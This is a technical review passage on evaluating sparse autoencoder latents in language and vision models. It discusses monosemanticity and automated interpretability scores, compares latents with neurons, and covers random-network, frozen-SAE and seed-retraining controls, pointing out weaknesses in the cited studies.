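Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that doesn't require anyone to name a theme. It measures how similar a unit's activating images are to one another. First, the unit's activations over a large set of images are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate vision network turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

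$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

Each pair of images counts in proportion to the product of their activations. Suppose two cat images activate a latent at 1 and 0.8, and a car image activates it at 0.5. All other images have an activation of 0, so any pair that includes one of them has no weight.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Weight × similarity |
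|---|---|---|---|
| First cat and second cat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| First cat and car | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Second cat and car | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.7 | 0.81 |

The score is 0.81 / 1.7, or about 0.48. It would be 0.9 if the latent did not respond to the car at all, and 0.75 if it responded to the car at only 0.1. A weak second meaning therefore lowers the score only a little, so the score is closer to a test of the peak claim than of purity.

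To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked paid workers on Mechanical Turk 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, workers chose the higher-scoring unit 56.6% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose with the gap and reached 100% for gaps between 0.8 and 0.9. In the main text of the paper's 2025 preprint, agreement rises from 55.7% to 93.5%, although a table in the appendix lists 100% for the widest gap.

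The published average agreement of 82.8% assumes that gaps of every size are equally common, but real gaps are usually smaller. In one of the SAEs from the study, the latents' scores averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random latents would typically differ by about 0.2. At gaps between 0.1 and 0.3, people agreed with the score about two-thirds to 70% of the time. The score is better at comparing large groups of latents than at choosing between two. Since people saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly, the study supports the score as a measure of the peak claim but doesn't test purity or coverage.

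The score also depends on the network used to measure similarity. For one set of CLIP latents, the average score was 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with a smaller CLIP model. People agreed with both versions about equally often, but a score of 0.6 means little unless the reader knows which network was used.

The score also depends on how broad a latent's theme is. A latent that responds equally to 100 similar cats and 100 similar cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, would score about 0.50. A latent for animals in general, whose images all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, would get the same score. In a Matryoshka SAE trained on photographs of plants and animals, the average score rose from 0.06 for the most general latents to 0.24 for the most specialised. The general latents may have been more polysemantic, or they may have had broader themes.

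The highest score in each of the largest SAEs was 1.00, which a latent would get if it activated on only two nearly identical photographs. These SAEs also contained latents that scored about −0.1, possibly because they activated on a few images that had nothing in common.

### The automated interpretability score

Bills and colleagues introduced a different measure for language models in 2023. One language model reads texts marked with a unit's activations and writes an explanation of what the unit responds to. Another model, or the same one, reads only the explanation and some new texts, and predicts the unit's activation on each token. With $a_t$ for the real activations, $p_t$ for the predictions, and bars for their averages, the automated interpretability score is the correlation

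$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}.$$

A unit can score well without being monosemantic. Suppose its activations on four tokens are 10 for a cat, 5 for a car, and 0 for two others. The explanation "cats" might lead to predictions of 10, 0, 0 and 0, which give a correlation of 0.87 despite missing the car. The explanation "cats and, more weakly, cars" could give a perfect 1. The score measures how well a short text predicts the unit's activations, and that text can list two unrelated subjects.

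The choice of test inputs also affects the score. A common method takes half of them from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and half at random. A latent that is rarely active is zero on most of the random inputs, so moderate activations hardly affect the score. Gaps in coverage are also easy to miss. If 1% of images contain a cat, five random images have about a 5% chance of including one.

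### Whether the measures agree

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the automated score to images and compared it with the standard measures for vision SAEs. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model described each square. A version of Google's Gemma then wrote an explanation from the captions and activations of five strongly activating images. It used that explanation to predict the activations for every square of ten more images, five strongly activating and five random. In one test, the average score was 0.35 with real captions and −0.01 with shuffled captions, so the predictions depended on what the images showed.

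The researchers tested all 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three vision models and three datasets. For each, they calculated seven measures, which included reconstruction accuracy, the share of latents active, the Monosemanticity Score and the automated score. Two others were coherence, which is the highest similarity between any two decoder directions, and the OOD score, which measures how far the decoder directions lie from real activation vectors.

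Chiaburu and colleagues counted a correlation between measures as high if its absolute value exceeded 0.6. Only the three pairs formed by coherence, the OOD score and the share of latents active met this threshold, and only one of those correlations had the expected sign. The Monosemanticity Score and the automated score did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with any other measure. They conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that latents are interpretable.

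That conclusion is reasonable, since the measures test different things, but several details weaken the evidence for it. Their printed formula for the Monosemanticity Score divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. In the example with two cats and a car, adding 997 images that don't activate the latent would reduce the score from 0.27 to about 0.0000016, although the latent hasn't changed. The results fit this formula. In all nine pairings of vision model and dataset, the SAE design with the most active latents had the highest average score and the one with the fewest had the lowest. (The preprint by Pach and colleagues printed a similar formula, but its scores of 1.00 for sparse latents are only plausible if they divided by the total weight.)

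They also used a different network to judge similarity for each vision model, and the choice of this network alone can change the score greatly. Their Monosemanticity Scores may therefore reflect sparsity and that choice more than monosemanticity.

The SAEs were unusual. In the simplest design, about half of the 12,288 latents were active at once, to reconstruct vectors of at most 768 numbers. This design's coherence was 0.2111 for two different vision models on all three datasets, although training on different activations should have produced different values. Random directions in a space of that size would have a similar coherence, so the decoder directions may have hardly moved from their random starting values. Another measure, the share of latent pairs that are ever active on the same image, was at or near its maximum of 1 in most combinations, so it was unlikely to correlate with anything.

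In the user study, 16 of 21 participants gave usable answers, and they examined only two latents, one for branches and one for water. They saw each latent's activations on five images, wrote an explanation, and then predicted its activations on ten more. Gemma and the participants tended to predict well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Both latents had an obvious theme that most participants identified, so the study doesn't show whether latents with low automated scores are the ones people find hard to understand.

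The correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, not individual latents. A more direct test would be to calculate both scores for several hundred latents from a single SAE, using the published formula for the Monosemanticity Score. People could then judge a sample of these latents, including some on which the two scores disagree.

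## Latents compared with neurons

Five studies have scored latents and neurons from the same layer by the same method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues published their comparison in October 2023. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) studied an image classifier, and Pach and colleagues studied CLIP. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) returned to language models with newer SAEs.

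| Study | Source of the units | Judge | Inputs judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP layer of a one-layer language model | One person, and Claude | Texts from the whole activation range |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Residual stream of small Pythia models | A language model | Strongest and random texts |
| Klindt and colleagues | Early layer of a ResNet-50 | Image-similarity measure | Five strongest images |
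| Pach and colleagues | Several layers of CLIP | Image-similarity measure | All images, weighted by activation |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 | Labels in the datasets | Labelled texts |

All five used real inputs from a dataset, not optimised ones. Gorton's study of InceptionV1 did show optimised images for both neurons and latents, but only for selected examples.

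The word "neuron" also means different things in these studies. Bricken and colleagues used an MLP layer, and Klindt and colleagues used the channels of a convolutional network. Most of the others used a transformer's residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status, so nobody had much reason to expect them to be monosemantic.

### Ratings by a person and by Claude

Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from them so that weaker activations would count too. One author rated these samples without knowing which units were latents, proposing an interpretation of each unit and awarding up to 14 points. The points reflected confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activating tokens and the tokens that the unit makes more likely in the model's output.

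The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not suggest what the neuron represented.

Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. However, the result depends on one person, who helped write the paper. The blinding may also have been imperfect. Neurons were active on much more of the random text than latents were, so someone familiar with both might have guessed which was which.

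In a larger automated test, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from up to 49 examples, then used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 new texts of nine tokens each. Half of the texts came from across the unit's activation range, 10 were random, and 20 contained the unit's strongest tokens in different contexts. Those 20 make the test harder, because an explanation like "the word *the*" would give wrong predictions for a latent that activates on "the" only in mathematical writing. Latents again scored clearly higher than neurons.

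Claude also used each explanation to judge which tokens the unit would make more likely in the model's output. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. SAE training uses only the layer's activations, not their effect on the output, so this result is evidence that latents correspond to something the model uses as well as to patterns in the text.

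Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. The neuron most correlated with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one example in Arabic script across all neurons.

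The latent sometimes misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second latent activates there instead. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because a program can easily recognise Arabic characters, so its purity may not be typical.

### Principal and independent components

Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with the original coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose readings are as statistically independent as possible.

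"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compared automated interpretability scores for 150 SAE latents and 150 units from each baseline. The scores were calculated from texts that strongly activated each unit and from random texts. The SAE had two latents for every coordinate of the activation vector. Latents scored well above every baseline in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about as well as ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the baselines.

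Cunningham and colleagues suggest two explanations. SAEs may work less well in later layers, or the automated score may not capture what later latents do. A latent near the output may be easiest to describe by the tokens it predicts, but the model that wrote the explanations was given only the texts that activated the latent. The tie with ICA is notable because ICA ran on only about four million activation vectors, whereas PCA used as much data as the SAE.

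Scores for individual latents varied widely. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring one was polysemantic according to its explanation, responding to the number 5 and more weakly to personal names and some nouns.

Another experiment tested how neatly latents isolate a behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice hands something to another person, the model has to name that person. Cunningham and colleagues replaced some of the latents' values with values from a sentence that used a different name, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards those for the second sentence. They needed to change fewer latents than PCA components for the same effect. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

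### Separating labelled concepts

Fereidouni and colleagues used texts that people had already labelled, for example by news topic or part of speech. They compared the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B with two Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

They first listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and counted how many appeared on every list, as a share of all the units listed. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the model's own coordinates and 18% among the latents of the smaller SAE. The larger SAE had less overlap on all five datasets. This measure is crude because a coordinate with high activation on all text will appear on every list, whether or not it distinguishes between the concepts.

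Their main measure compares the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. If $p_i$ is the distribution for concept $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy in bits, the separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

It is 0 when a unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. These are the averages over all units:

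| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Latents scored higher on every dataset, but separability differs from monosemanticity. A unit whose activation is always 2 on sports articles and 8 on business articles would score 1 on those two topics, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, though it would not by the purity standard. A latent that responds only to semicolons would be pure, but it would score close to 0 if semicolons were equally common in both topics.

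The score also favours sparse units through a rule that automatically gives a unit a score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept. A latent that activates on only one text in the sample therefore gets a perfect score, and one that activates on two texts chosen at random from four equally common topics has a 25% chance of getting one. Coordinates of a hidden state rarely benefit from this rule because they are almost never exactly zero. Rare latents also benefit because distributions estimated from a few activations tend to look different even when the underlying ones are the same. Smoothing the estimates reduces this effect but does not remove it.

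An experiment on removing concepts avoids these problems because it measures the model's behaviour. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model fail on one concept while disturbing the others as little as possible. Their method reduces each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept. It worked better on latents than on the model's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. An earlier method, which reduces a unit's activation according to how well the unit identifies the concept, worked better on latents in all 40.

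When Fereidouni and colleagues instead set the chosen units to zero, latents outperformed neurons in only 19 of the 40 comparisons. They conclude that this intervention is too coarse to exploit the latents' greater separability. But setting the chosen latents to zero should have worked particularly well if each represented only the target concept, so the result suggests that many of the latents most active for a concept also carry information about others.

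### CLIP neurons and latents

Pach and colleagues calculated their Monosemanticity Score for every neuron and latent in several layers of CLIP. They used two SAE designs with between one and 64 times as many latents as neurons, and allowed about 20 latents to be active per image. These are the average scores for their Matryoshka SAEs, calculated using DINOv2 to measure image similarity.

| Layer | Neurons | Same number of latents | 4 times as many | 64 times as many |
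|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0135 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.0135 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.0135 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 23 | 0.0135 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Final projection | 0.0135 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

At the final projection, about 90% of latents scored higher than the neurons even when there were equal numbers of each, so the advantage doesn't depend on having extra units. Wider SAEs had higher best scores, but the average score eventually fell as width increased. Part of the rise in the best score is expected because an SAE 64 times as wide has 64 times as many chances to produce an exceptional latent.

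The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform. They average 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.0004, and the highest score also rounds to 0.01. It would be surprising if no CLIP neuron were more monosemantic than the rest, so the way the score rescales activations is a better explanation for the uniformity.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on ten photographs of cats and close to 0 on almost all of 990 others, and its lowest activation is −4. Rescaling turns the activations of 4 into 1 and the near-zero ones into about 0.5, although the neuron barely responds to those photographs. Nearly all the weight then comes from pairs of unrelated photographs. If two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.9 and any other pair has 0.0135, the neuron scores 0.014. If activations near zero counted as inactive, it would score 0.9.

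The neurons' score of 0.0135 is therefore probably the average similarity of two random photographs, and almost any unit that is active on every image would get it. A fairer comparison would first make the neurons as sparse as the latents. With 20 of 768 latents active on each image, the average latent is active on 2.6% of images, so one could keep each neuron's strongest 2.6% of activations and set the rest to zero.

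The apparent size of the gap also depends on which model measures similarity. With a smaller CLIP model, neurons at the final projection averaged 0.48 and an equal number of latents averaged 0.59. The relative difference is much smaller than with DINOv2, where the averages were 0.0135 and 0.16, but CLIP also gives random photographs higher similarity scores. As a share of the distance from the neurons' average to a perfect score of 1, the latents' advantage is about 21% with CLIP and 15% with DINOv2.

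Stronger sparsity also raised the average score, from 0.07 with 50 active latents to 0.16 with 20, 0.19 with ten and 0.37 with one. (The table of these results describes an SAE with 16 times as many latents as neurons, but its figures for 20 active latents match those reported elsewhere for an SAE with equal numbers of latents and neurons.) Over the same range, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 74.9% to 31.3%, so the SAE with the highest score described the network least accurately.

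Pach and colleagues' user study could be used to compare latents with neurons without the rescaling problem, because it included both and people judged only the 16 strongest images. The researchers report how often people agreed with the score, but not how often they preferred a latent to a neuron. Others could calculate this from the individual judgements, which the researchers planned to release.

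### Clusters that beat latents

Klindt and colleagues compared 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 with directions found by several methods. The network was a public copy trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each direction, they took the five images that activated it most and averaged their similarity according to LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. They did not use optimised images because earlier studies had found that people understood these less well than photographs.

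Latents scored higher than neurons, but K-means clustering scored higher than both. K-means divides the activation vectors into a chosen number of groups, placing each vector in the group with the nearest centre. The centres serve as directions. Scores are in arbitrary units, and values closer to zero are better. K-means directions averaged −0.0159, and the best SAE averaged −0.0188. K-means scored higher than the neurons even with the same number of directions, 256, and using more or fewer made little difference.

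The measure suits K-means, because images at the centre of a cluster have similar activation vectors and so tend to look alike. An SAE has a harder task, because it represents a photograph of a red car as a sum of several latents, perhaps one for red and another for wheels, whereas K-means assigns it to a single cluster. In that respect K-means resembles the CLIP SAE with a single active latent, which had the highest Monosemanticity Scores and the worst reconstruction.

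The SAE may also have been undertrained, and a better one might have closed the gap. It was trained on 50,000 activation vectors, each used 200 times. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion vectors without repeats and found that more data made latents easier to interpret.

We can learn little about abstract concepts from this result, because Klindt and colleagues limited most of their analysis to one early layer. They had checked LPIPS against people's answers from an earlier study and found reasonable agreement only in the early layers. They also tested how well the images that activated a unit most strongly predicted its response to other images, including ones that activated it only moderately. K-means directions were more predictable than neurons throughout. Their advantage was largest when the prediction relied on average colour and smaller when it relied on the subject of the photograph.

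### Matching how often units are active

Neurons are active much more often than latents, which affects almost any score. In Bricken and colleagues' automated test, 88% of latents' activations on random text were zero, compared with 54% of neurons'. (The first figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that latents are typically active on no more than one token in 1,000.)

The test used by Cunningham and colleagues combines strongly activating texts with random ones. For a sparse latent, the predicting model mainly has to tell large activations from zeros. For a unit that is active on half of all tokens, the model must also predict many moderate values, which is harder even if the unit has a clear theme.

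Restoring the natural frequency of activations causes the opposite problem. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting each text by how often texts like it occur, and many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. Suppose a latent activates on 100 of a million tokens, and an explanation correctly predicts all 100 but also wrongly predicts an activation on 0.1% of the rest, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. If every activation is either on or off, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.30. With the same false-alarm rate, the correlation for a neuron that activates on half the tokens would be 0.999.

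Neither scheme is neutral, so making neurons as sparse as latents would be more informative than changing the weights. If neurons scored as well as latents when only their strongest 1% of activations were kept, the latents' advantage would come mainly from sparsity. If latents still scored higher, the advantage would come from their directions. A threshold would not separate the concepts in a neuron like InceptionV1's unit 55, which responds strongly to both cats and cars.

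### Choosing the units and the activations

Bricken and colleagues rated a random set of latents and neurons. Their Arabic example and Gorton's comparisons in InceptionV1 instead started from a clear latent, which favours latents in the comparison.

Excluding inactive and rarely active latents also affects the result. Of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 that never activated on 100 million examples and 292 that activated on fewer than one in a million. The first group had no activations to rate, and the researchers found almost none of the second group interpretable. Together, the two groups made up 11% of the dictionary. If they had been included with scores of zero, the median would have fallen to the score at about the 44th percentile of the remaining latents, which is probably too small a change to close the gap with neurons.

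In other SAEs, the choice could decide the outcome. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that more than half of the latents formed a group that activated very rarely. Almost all latents in this group had nearly the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. Counting them as failures would make the median latent uninterpretable. A study should therefore report how many latents it leaves out, and ideally give the result with and without them.

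The range of activations matters as much as the choice of units. Klindt and colleagues' score uses only five images per unit, so it tests the claim about peak activations. Bricken and colleagues covered the whole range, but in intervals of equal width. This gives strong activations more influence than they would have in a random sample, because weak activations are usually much more common. Their latents also matched their interpretations better at higher activations.

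One argument for emphasising strong activations is that they have larger effects on the model's predictions. This is convincing for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. But in a deeper network, later layers can amplify the effect of a weak activation or cancel that of a strong one.

Comparing the interpretability of latents and neurons requires the same people to judge both in the same way. Ratings of latents alone show how interpretable latents are, but not how they compare with neurons, however many latents a study covers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, examines about 6,600 features extracted by SAEs.

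### How demanding the standard is

Improving on neurons is not very difficult, and methods much simpler than SAEs can do it. Klindt and colleagues put the activations of the neurons in their layer on a common scale, then added them for every pair. Most sums were less interpretable than the better neuron of the pair, but a fair number were more interpretable than either. K-means directions also did better than individual neurons recorded in monkey visual cortex.

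Beating the original coordinates is an even lower standard in the residual stream. ICA and K-means are more demanding baselines there because, like SAEs, they learn their directions from the data. Cunningham and colleagues' SAE beat ICA in early layers but not clearly in later ones. Fereidouni and colleagues' separability scores and Pach and colleagues' scores for CLIP compare latents only with the original coordinates, so they do not show how well a simpler method would have done.

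Together, a layer's neurons describe it completely, which is an advantage over latents that none of these scores reflect. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with their main SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions, measured by loss. The remaining 21% lies in the reconstruction error, which the scores omit because no latents represent it. If the activations that are hardest to interpret are also the hardest to reconstruct sparsely, the SAE could look more monosemantic partly because it leaves them out.

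## Controls with random networks, random dictionaries and retraining

Latents can score higher than neurons without corresponding to anything the network learned. A clear optimised prompt might reflect a regularity in the text itself, a direction that looks meaningful by chance in a very large dictionary, or one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations. Researchers have tested these possibilities by training SAEs on random networks, fixing parts of an SAE at random values, and retraining SAEs from a different random start.

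### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so if its latents score as well as a trained network's, a high score can't be evidence of learning.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on three random versions of it. One was the model before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings.

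Another control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the word "small", for example, never had the same vector twice. The score ought to fail in this case.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE, then used them to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

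One possible reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure in the input. If the input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $z$ their strengths, a random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A random network gives the features in its input new directions but leaves their strengths as sparse as before, so an SAE might still find them. In small experiments, a random two-layer network also seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

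Many latents from the random networks each responded to a single token. One fired on "small" and another on "tasks". A third fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A prompt search on this third latent could easily produce a readable sentence about Tony Stark, and a reader might then call the latent a Marvel feature, although the network's weights are random.

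The automated score does not capture this difference in variety. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. A latent that responds to prompts containing "hive", "beeswax" and "queen excluder" would therefore be better evidence of learning than one that responds to several prompts that all contain "hive". But the trained embeddings alone might produce this grouping, so the right comparison is the random version that keeps them.

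Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained models. Random networks also don't always score well. Bricken and colleagues' automated scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the input the way word meanings are in text. A random chess network would then have less existing structure to pass on from its input.

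### SAEs with random parts

The directions an SAE learns could also matter less than they seem to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had limited freedom to learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
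- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents for each coordinate of the activation vector. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma and one SAE design, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a labelled concept, such as a programming language. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without changing others.

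| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

GPT-4o-mini also used written explanations to predict which texts activated each latent. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

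Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match ordinary SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline came close to ordinary SAEs on all of them. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

The editing score is also a weak test in two of the three layers tested. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving other facts, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in those layers, so the baselines had little room to do worse.

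Directions in the soft-frozen decoder can still move considerably closer to a feature during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is extremely unlikely to have a cosine of 0.8 or more with any given feature, but this doesn't rule out a learned cosine of 0.6. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which still allows 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. Small learned adjustments may be enough to do well on these tests.

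For feature visualisation, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because activation maximisation follows the encoder direction. A latent with a frozen decoder can still learn what to respond to, so a clear optimised prompt would not be surprising. With a frozen encoder, the direction being visualised is random. If some of these latents are interpretable, one clear prompt is not enough to show that training found a special direction. Similarly, many of the images that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced for random directions in 2017 were interpretable.

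Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three, although designs of this kind explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently. On Gemma, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen versions.

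One defence of SAEs is that latents represent features in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the five most useful latents for each concept, and the best baseline trailed the ordinary SAE by 3.0% to 7.9%. Five latents may be too few to test this defence. If the defence is right, it undermines the practice of visualising a single latent and naming it.

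Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Choosing a different score may not help, because Chiaburu and colleagues found that measures for vision SAEs disagree with one another.

### Retraining with another seed

If latents are the network's own units, SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initialisations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to make their directions as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

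Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

Unshared latents can be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but a clear explanation or a clear optimised prompt doesn't mean that a second SAE would contain the same latent.

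Larger SAEs agree less between training seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of latents match between seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% in SAEs with 4,096 and 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768. (The largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active latents.) Paulo and Belrose found more agreement after longer training and in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

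In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined latents that don't recur across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and searched each for close matches to the latents of a reference SAE, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10%, the unstable ones, recurred in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8% after ten billion tokens.

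Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed to compensate for their lower activity. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often than explanations of stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%).

Unstable latents can still cover the same part of activation space in every SAE. Suppose some features lie in a plane, and one SAE has decoder directions in that plane at 0°, 120° and 240°. It can reconstruct any vector in the plane from at most two of them. A second SAE with directions at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same, but each of its directions is 60° from the nearest one in the first SAE. The cosine similarity between those nearest directions is only 0.5, so none of the latents match.

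Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They placed 80 features throughout a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 recurred almost every time, while latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for much of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents.

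Some overlap would occur by chance, because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. However, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on other SAEs, which is stronger evidence that unstable latents tend to lie in particular regions. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

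To test whether a latent depends on the SAE's training seed, researchers would have to retrain the SAE with a different seed, find the closest latent and optimise a prompt for that one too. Running a prompt search from several starting prompts doesn't test this, since every run targets the same latent. If the latents come from a shared plane, the prompts for each SAE could be clear but about slightly different subjects.

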